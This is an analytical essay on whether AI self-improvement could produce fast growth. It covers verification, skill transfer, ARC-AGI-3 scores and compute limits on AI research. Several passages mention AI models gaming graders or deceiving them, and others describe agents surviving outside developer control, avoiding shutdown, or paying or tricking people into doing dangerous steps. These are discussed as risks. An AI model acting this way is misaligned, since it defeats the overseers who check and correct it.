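Chen and colleagues give much the same ranking of the signals AI systems can use to improve themselves. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by tests and other results of running code, then AI judges, then the model's own confidence in its answers. Their survey concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification", after finding that systems in the papers it covered improved most where the signal was strongest.

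They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Some of it may come from researchers' choice of topics, since experiments with code and mathematics are quicker and easier to publish. But one experiment in the survey tests the idea more directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough for their revisions to start adding new information again.

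The best evidence on the other side is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran several weeks of training for another model without human help. It finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it detected that the score guiding its work kept rising while an external score did not change. It then started treating suspiciously high values of its own score as a bad sign. An AI system can therefore sometimes detect that its measure of success has become unreliable, though this one had an independent score to compare it with.

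Even a perfect checker wouldn't choose the goal. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can pass every check while working on a question that is no longer worth answering. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that gets better at its tasks doesn't necessarily get better at producing further improvements. An accelerating process needs that second ability, so someone would have to check for it separately.

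The effort of checking an agent's work is therefore a weak objection to the case for fast growth where a computer can score the work, which includes much AI research. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that AI will soon run the whole research process well, or become equally good at law, management and politics.

### Can AI do the checking?

Other agents could do the checking. Pointing out a flaw is often easier than avoiding it, and a good reviewer can make the flaw easy for a person to confirm. Suppose a reviewing agent notices that the calendar program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. The agent can write a test that fails because of the error, and the developer can run it in seconds. This shortens a two-hour review to one minute, at least for the mistakes the agent finds. OpenAI reports that flaws in its coding evaluations are already easier to detect than they were a short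 time ago.

However, an imperfect checker becomes much less useful as the task gets harder. One checker might accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. Most work at the edge of an agent's ability is like the second case.

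Using more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers that each miss a tenth of all errors would together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent. If all three are copies of the same model, they may miss the same tenth. Chen and colleagues describe training methods in which a model grades itself and over-rewards its most confident mistakes. An agent can also learn what its AI grader rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at aiming for that, which may not be what the user wanted.

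Formal methods avoid this problem by giving ordinary software the same kind of proof that mathematicians now get from Lean. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* warns that models may one day write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which would make it very difficult to tell whether the models were acting as intended. People could trust such a program without reading it if a computer had checked a proof that it does what they want. But they would first have to write a precise specification of what they want. A developer can specify that a calendar must never lose an appointment, but it is much harder to write a formula for good legal advice or for a successor model that has no hidden goals.

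Both replies weaken the objection, and they could weaken it quickly in software, where AI can write the code, the tests and the proofs. They weaken it less for research judgement. An AI reviewer that scores near chance on *TASTE* is a poor check on another AI's choice of experiments, and a formal proof can't show that the choice was good.

### Skipping the checks

Companies can also stop checking. In the cost model, human time then falls to zero, so checking no longer limits how fast the company can go, but the mistakes remain. An agent that is right 90% of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. If a project has ten steps that each rely on the one before, the agent has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

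Those mistakes cost money, so no sensible company would drop every check. But some mistakes cost money sooner than others. A bug that crashes a training run does so the same day, while a model that has learned to deceive its graders may look like a success for months. A company racing a competitor therefore has good reason to keep the checks that protect its product and cut the ones that protect everyone else, which would remove much of the delay that checking causes.

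Checking work may also slow safety research more than research that makes AI more capable. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can hand a task even to an AI they don't trust if the result is a number that anyone can verify, and that AI companies increasingly automate such tasks to make their models more capable. Some safety tasks also fit this description, such as measuring how well a model resists attempts to get around its rules. Others don't, such as predicting whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires researchers to work out what a model believes and intends. If agents mainly speed up work that a computer can score, companies could build much more capable models long before they can tell whether those models are safe.

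## Does superiority in some tasks lead to superiority in most?

AI has improved most in programming and mathematics, which are among the easiest kinds of work for a computer to check. Forecasters who expect fast growth often argue that agents have overtaken people at both and so will soon overtake them at nearly everything.

Superiority in some tasks could lead to superiority in most in two ways. The skill might carry over, so that an agent trained to prove theorems also becomes better at negotiating. Or developers might reuse the training method, teaching an agent to negotiate much as they taught it to prove theorems. Most of the objections are about whether skills carry over, while the best reply is about reusing methods.

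### Skills follow practice

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, makes the simplest objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. Like Reed, he thinks models get better at a task mainly because people work on it. When a new benchmark comes out, the best models may score 0–5%, but their scores soon rise sharply. Lambert says this happens because AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals, paying thousands to millions of dollars for practice data that looks almost identical to the test. If he is right, the rising scores show only that developers can improve what they choose to work on, not that models are becoming more intelligent in general.

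Training on one skill sometimes improves another. Lambert's own team found that a small set of synthetic exercises in following instructions also improved a model's mathematics, though he calls this a lucky find. The synthetic programming problems also improved a small model's mathematics, and Mercor's law exercises helped somewhat on other professional tests. But these gains were between fairly similar skills. Code and mathematics both reward careful reasoning in small steps, and neither is much like managing a team.

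Even Davidson, who expects an intelligence explosion, says in his article for Forethought that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an abstract reasoning competition, similarly concluded that leading models still reasoned better about subjects that their training had covered well.

Outsiders can't easily measure how far skills transfer from one task to another. In a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that testing for transfer requires knowing what the model practised, which companies don't disclose. An agent that books flights well might be applying skills it learned from coding, or it might have practised on ten thousand imitation airline websites.

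Lambert underestimated how far practice can take a model. In 2025 he saw no sign that language models would pull far ahead of people in a single field, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo had in Go, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. His doubts about how far such skill spreads to other fields mostly still stand, because mathematics is one of the fields in which models get the most practice.

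### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks also overrepresent the tasks that AI does well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests remembered knowledge. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating it would change the profession far more.

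Suppose there are 100 kinds of office work, and a computer can score performance on 30 of them. If AI beats people at 27 of those 30 but at only 5 of the other 70, benchmarks limited to the 30 will show it ahead on 90% of tasks, when it is ahead on 32% of all 100.

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work suggests how much benchmarks can miss. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. All the tasks came from one research group, so another employer might find a smaller gap, or one in the other direction.

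Mowshowitz suggests one possible reason for the gap. He finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. A typical benchmark question states what counts as an answer, so this weakness would hardly affect the score.

The index treats performance as if it came largely from one underlying ability. In its simplest form, the idea is that

score of model *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

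where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* is how much the test depends on that ability, and *e* is everything else. If *e* is always small, a model that gets better at coding because its *g* has risen will get better at everything else too. Genewein and colleagues think well of a technique based on roughly this idea, called benchmark stitching, which puts different models and tests on one scale. They consider it a sound way to extrapolate progress.

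Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but that is weaker evidence for a common ability than it seems. In a primary school, the taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, newer models usually have more computing power and more practice in many fields, so their scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Comparing models at the same overall level removes much of this effect. When Epoch compared Astra and Fable this way, *e* was large enough to matter a great deal to anyone choosing between them.

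### Is general intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, has a more fundamental objection. Since 2017 he has argued that intelligence is always specialised for some set of problems, and that the human mind is specialised for the problems of being human. If he is right, general intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of than people do.

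Chollet draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. But in nearly all of those problems, the past doesn't help predict what comes next. The real world has patterns, and some methods are much better than others at finding them.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure that allows for this. An agent's score is

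Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(μ),

where the sum covers every task μ that a computer could simulate, *V*(μ) is how well the agent does on that task, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much, so simple patterns dominate and noise counts for almost nothing.

General intelligence can therefore be a single quantity in theory, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a loose guide. They also note that a system's abilities may be uneven compared with a person's. If two kinds of task count equally, an agent that scores 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other has the same average as an agent that scores 0.7 on both. A hospital couldn't tell from a rise in the average whether it could put the agent in charge of a ward.

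Chollet also distinguishes skill from the efficiency with which a learner acquires it, which is more useful for forecasting. With enough practice data, a developer can train a system to be skilled at almost any single task, so that skill is weak evidence of how well the system learns. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. AlphaZero learned chess far less efficiently than humans do, since it needed tens of millions of games.

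### When rivals have the same agent

Narayanan doubts that some of the abilities people worry about are possible in theory. Running a successful company requires an edge over competitors. If an AI is good at running companies, competitors can use the same AI, and the edge disappears. Similarly, two candidates with the same brilliant adviser can't both win an election.

Cotra agreed that such skills depend on the competition, and gave an example from the writer Steve Newman. Suppose you measured AI's programming ability by the share of open problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI solves instead of people. Once AI could fix one type of bug, programmers would use it to clear all bugs of that type. The remaining problems would be the ones AI couldn't solve, so the measure might barely move however much AI improved.

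But she didn't find this reassuring, because if every company uses AI, a human without it can't compete. Chief executives may have to let AI make all their decisions because their rivals do, which would leave them only nominally in charge. Narayanan replied that the world is "definitely headed" there, but compared it to companies' dependence on the internet and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He expects jobs to keep shifting over decades towards whatever AI can't yet do.

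Narayanan is right that "superhuman at business" isn't a fixed level that a model can reach. But his argument assumes that rivals have equally good AI. A developer that kept its best model to itself would have an advantage, and so would an AI system much better than the ones people used to defend themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human ability to be close to the limit in many fields. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because the outcomes depend so much on chance.

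A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. A person who says 65% averages 0.2125, about 1% worse, and greater intelligence would not widen that gap. But that 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. If a system that had read every local newspaper could tell that the true chance was 95%, its expected score would be below 0.05.

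An AI might not need to be better than the best human persuader to influence more people, because a company can run a million copies of a model, while a person can hold only one serious conversation at a time.

### Trained networks and learning methods

Davidson replies that people confuse trained networks with learning methods, which often work well outside the field they were developed for. A trained network usually does badly outside its field, as the chess version of AlphaZero would at Go. But AlphaZero's learning method mastered several games, and the transformer, which was first used to process text, turned out to work for images, sound and controlling robots. The human way of learning evolved for life as hunter-gatherers on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

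Davidson adds that AI companies are in a much better position than evolution was, because they can check whether a method that works for one task also works for others. There was no such check during human evolution, when better hunters were never tested on unrelated tasks such as accounting.

This distinction defeats the crude version of the objection, that AI can't master medicine because a coding model knows little about it. But a method that works in a new field may still need a lot of data or practice there. To learn shogi, AlphaZero's method had to start again and play a huge number of games, and it needed exact rules and an exact score for each kind of game. Transformers also needed very large collections of images to become good at working with them. Of Davidson's three examples, only people learn very different things from modest amounts of practice.

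The human example also has a selection effect. People invented writing, bookkeeping and most modern jobs, and kept the versions they could learn. This can't fully explain human success, because people also learned quantum mechanics, which nobody designed to suit the human brain. Still, the selection effect makes the human record look somewhat better than it would on tasks no one had adapted to people.

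Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that no single breakthrough will make learning efficient for all tasks. They point out that language models already learn efficiently from examples in the text they are given, but only for a limited set of tasks.

That kind of learning also blurs Davidson's distinction. When a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, its weights don't change, so the trained network itself must contain a learning method. AlphaZero's chess network had no such method. Chollet's latest test is meant to measure how well today's networks learn things they have never seen.

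### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. An agent that needs many more actions gets a lower score, so the test measures how much experience the agent needs as well as whether it succeeds.

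ARC Prize reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features from the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1% soon after the March 2026 launch, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The summer scores below come from another report in The Decoder, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the most recent scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

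| Period in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people even when it won. In a separate run where the model could write code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game. It then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

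This is the best evidence so far that a trained network can learn something new as efficiently as a person. The evidence isn't limited to the largest companies' models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agent tried short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder did not train it on the test games.

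Lambert's suspicion still applies. Once the format was public, any developer could have built thousands of similar games for its models to practise on, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from that. Another reason not to read too much into these scores is that a system can evidently do respectably on abstract puzzles without being good at much else. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. That model is about 2,300 times smaller than the open model Frieder started from, and surely far too small to be useful as a general assistant.

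ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove general intelligence, because its games are small, predictable and closed. It plans to launch a successor in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Reading too much into a failure

The best AI score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from below 1% in the spring to 100% eight months later. People found the games manageable, so a sceptic could have cited the spring scores as proof that AI was nowhere near human learning.

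Part of the early failure came from how the models were tested, not from a lack of intelligence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly when it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The official software was discarding the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI switched on two settings, one to keep the reasoning and the other to condense long histories. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

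An odd failure can come from a badly chosen set-up, a gap in training that developers can fill in weeks, or a lasting weakness in how the system learns. Only a lasting weakness is a reason to expect a long delay, and a single failure is rarely enough to identify which of the three is responsible. People can run companies even though they fall for optical illusions that a simple program would measure correctly.

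It would also be wrong to blame every failure on the set-up. The standard version still gives a model all the information it needs to win, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should cope with it. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill at work. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard version and also did better on Epoch's real tasks. Two models are far too few to show a connection, but it would be worth checking whether the pattern holds across more models.

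### From digital tasks to people and machines

Davidson assumes in his plan that a learning method that works on digital tasks as different as using accounting software and playing the online game *World of Warcraft* will probably work on physical and social tasks too. The range of digital tasks is already vast, and he sees the physical world as one further step.

But most digital tests are alike in that a developer can restart them, run them quickly and score them clearly. Suppose you think it equally likely that a method works everywhere and that it works only under those conditions. You would expect it to pass twenty digital tests either way, so twenty successes shouldn't change your view. Now suppose its chance of success on a building site is 90% if it works everywhere and 10% if it doesn't. One success there would raise your confidence that it works everywhere from 50% to 90%. Davidson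 wants companies to include a few real-world tasks, and those few would provide stronger evidence than any number of extra digital ones.

AI may struggle with physical work. Lambert describes progress in robotics as a slow grind. Robots have different controls from one another and from software, and even DeepMind's best-known attempts to train one system for many kinds of control task had major limitations. A robot's parts also wear out and its surroundings change, so it might need constant retraining just to perform as well as before. However, these are problems with today's methods, and Davidson's argument is about methods that AI has yet to invent.

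Social tasks are also difficult because people react to what an agent does, whereas a maze stays the same after it is solved. For example, a customer who catches an agent in a lie may refuse to deal with it again. *World of Warcraft* tests this a little because it is full of other players, but they have far less to lose than an employee or a voter.

So success at some digital tasks is good evidence that agents will succeed at others, including most AI research, but only moderate evidence that they will succeed at non-digital tasks. Difficulty with non-digital tasks could delay general superiority by years. If Davidson is right that better learning methods come first, the delay might be much shorter.

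### A few skills may be enough

Even a long delay might offer little protection, because a catastrophe doesn't require an AI that is better than people at everything. Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when AI will be able to do every job, which depends on the slowest fields, such as medicine and law. Her own concern was where the first disastrous use might occur, and that depends on the fastest fields. She worried about abilities such as making money, surviving outside the developer's control and avoiding shutdown.

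Uneven abilities could still hinder a dangerous plan that requires several skills. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of the first four but only 5% at the fifth. Its overall chance is about 3%. But the agent might be able to pay someone to do the fifth step, or trick them into it. If that worked 80% of the time, its overall chance would be over 50%. So being unable to do laboratory work makes an agent less of a threat only if it can't find someone else to do it.

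The order in which agents gain abilities also matters. They are already much better at programming than at judging which research is worth doing or understanding what people want from them. Mowshowitz calls Astra's mix of high intelligence and low wisdom a "nightmare combination" at a time when AI is starting to automate AI research. A company might reasonably decide that such a system is good enough to design its successor, and give it the job well before it is good at understanding what the company wants.

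## Can AI speed up AI research when computing power is limited?

Doubts that growth will be fast are hardest to defend in AI research. The work happens almost entirely on computers, researchers can quickly test many ideas on small models, and an AI company controls the chips, the tasks and the grading. Objections about slow feedback and scarce data are therefore much weaker here than in medicine or law, though agents still have poor judgement about which research is worth doing.

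The best remaining objection is that computing power limits AI research. If an AI company could suddenly run a million AI researchers, they would have plenty of ideas to test but no more chips than the company had before. How much they would speed up progress depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how much computing power it takes to test them.

### Does each improvement speed up the next?

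The simplest model of AI improving itself is

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful research AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and *k* sets the overall pace. *A* appears on both sides because AI does the research. The exponent *r* combines two opposing effects. Better software provides more AI researchers, which raises *r*, but researchers find the easy improvements first, which lowers it.

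If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and *A* reaches infinity at a fixed date, so the model has to break down before then. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. After ten years, *A* reaches 36 if *r* is 0.5 and about 22,000 if *r* is 1. If *r* is 2, *A* becomes infinite after one year.

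Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1. If that pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit within eight months.

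Progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. In another of their examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer. Software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. But this progress would start from AI that can already do all of AI research. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but not a year of major change.

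### How large are the returns?

Nobody can measure *r* directly until AI does all the research, so Eth and Davidson looked at research by people. They define the returns to research, *s*, as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI takes over the research, *r* = 2 − 1/*s*, so *r* is above 1 whenever *s* is.

Their best evidence comes from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022. The computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its median estimate of the returns was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way to solve planning problems), 1.6 for the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs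 that solve logic problems.

These estimates mostly measure efficiency, so they miss many of the improvements that let models do new things. Eth and Davidson allowed for this and guessed that the returns are between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew over the same years and may have caused some of the improvement. This correction could easily determine whether progress accelerates. If researchers and computing power grew equally fast and contributed equally, the returns to researchers alone would be half of 1.4, or 0.7, and progress would fizzle.

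A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
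| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting point is a direct statistical estimate. The rest are rough corrections, and the final answer is close enough to 1 that any of the larger ones could reverse the conclusion. Without the second row, for example, the result is about 0.6. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, only slightly better than even, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

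Even if progress accelerates, software efficiency must eventually reach a limit. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research would need about 10²⁸ calculations for its training, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴. On those figures, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought thinks it could then surpass the brain, for a total improvement of between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold, but admits that this range involves a lot of guesswork.

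### More researchers, same chips

The computing objection is easier to state with a second formula. Economists often use it to describe how far workers can make up for a lack of machines:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and *α* is the weight on experiments. *Y*, *L* and *K* all equal 1 today. The important number is *ρ*, which describes how easily labour can replace experiments.

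Suppose *K* stays at 1 and *α* is 0.5. If *ρ* is negative, the *L*^*ρ* term shrinks towards zero as the company adds researchers, and *Y* can never exceed 0.5^(1/*ρ*). If *ρ* is −1, this cap is 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the pace. If *ρ* is −0.25, the cap is 16. As *ρ* approaches zero, the cap rises without limit and *Y* approaches the square root of *L*, so 100 times the labour makes progress about 10 times as fast.

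| *ρ* | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| near 0 | 10 | 100 | no cap |

Davidson discusses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American factories in which *ρ* was about −0.4. If AI research works like that, even superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Good ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow once it got near that limit. Davidson says estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

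Factories are an odd guide to AI research, but until 2025 there was little else to go on.

### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate using data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

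Their method relies on prices. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. A company that can use computing in place of researchers should respond by buying far more computing per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated *σ* in

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*c*) + constant,

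where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of computing power. The two measures are related by *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), so a *σ* above 1 means there is no cap and a *σ* below 1 means there is one.

This version of the model gives a *σ* of 2.58, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.6. At that value, labour can easily replace computing, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

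But the number of large experiments a company can run may be a better measure than its amount of computing power. If researchers learn most from experiments nearly as large as the latest models, those experiments need more computing power as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts how many such experiments a company can run, which in practice means adding the computing power used for training to the equation. *σ* then fell to −0.10. A value below zero makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments wouldn't speed up progress at all.

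The same 27 observations therefore support both an explosion and no speed-up, because computing power was getting cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If research depends on computing power, this suggests they were replacing people with computing, but if it depends on large experiments, it suggests they were paying more for something essential.

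Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first estimate, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar.

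If *σ* is below 1, they think an explosion is implausible, because the contribution from extra AI researchers would soon reach its cap. An explosion would then require software to improve at an ever faster rate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Davidson's best reply is that researchers need experiments, and better software lets them run more experiments with the same computing power. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that quality. In the formula, doubling both *L* and *K* doubles *Y* whatever *ρ* is, so the cap disappears because it depended on *K* staying fixed.

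A sceptic can answer that this works only for experiments on older models. As the best models improve, an experiment close to their size keeps using the same share of the company's chips. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. Davidson also notes that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has been falling for a decade, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed down.

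The second response is good evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both grew over that decade, and either could have made up for the missing experiments. During a software intelligence explosion, computing power would stop growing.

There is some evidence that small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, it's easier to predict how a familiar method will behave at a larger size than to find out whether an unfamiliar one will work there. An idea that fails on a small model might still work on a large one, and a company that ran only small experiments wouldn't find that out.

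Davidson also argues that the factory figures describe hiring more workers, not better or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that talent can make up for a lot of computing power, but it is only a guess, and AI researchers have an obvious reason to think talent matters.

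Making AI researchers think faster may help more than adding copies of them. In a scenario from Forethought's follow-up, each human researcher is replaced with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. The calculation assumes that *ρ* is zero and that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. The extra copies then make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the extra speed multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought's final estimate is more cautious, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32.

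Davidson doubts that the economic data could settle the question. Economists usually estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would increase research labour many thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Human firms take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI might need only days or weeks. These are reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they don't provide a better estimate of *ρ*.

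His remaining argument is from plausibility: he thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely make progress more than ten times as fast. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and make every program on the chips more efficient. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better tools for existing models. Because a company needs only one of these routes to work, he expects *ρ* to lie between −0.2 and 0. He concedes that a sceptic could simply insist that the maximum speed of progress is low.

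Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI could achieve a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that would be five years of progress in one. Forethought's follow-up looks more optimistic, with a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one and a 20% chance of at least ten. But its model assumes there is no hard cap on what extra labour can do, and Davidson and his critics disagree about whether such a cap exists.

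The disagreement about *ρ* also matters less at the start than later. With 100 times the labour, progress is about 5 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.25 and 10 times as fast if it is near zero. With 10,000 times the labour, progress is 11 times and 100 times as fast, respectively. A shortage of chips might therefore keep the most extreme forecasts from coming true while still allowing several years of progress in one year.

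### What has happened inside the companies?

The companies' own records can now provide some evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and it suggested two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

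It is harder to tell how much of this speed-up AI caused. METR tentatively estimated 80%, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of it came from growth in the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli uses this kind of reasoning to put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

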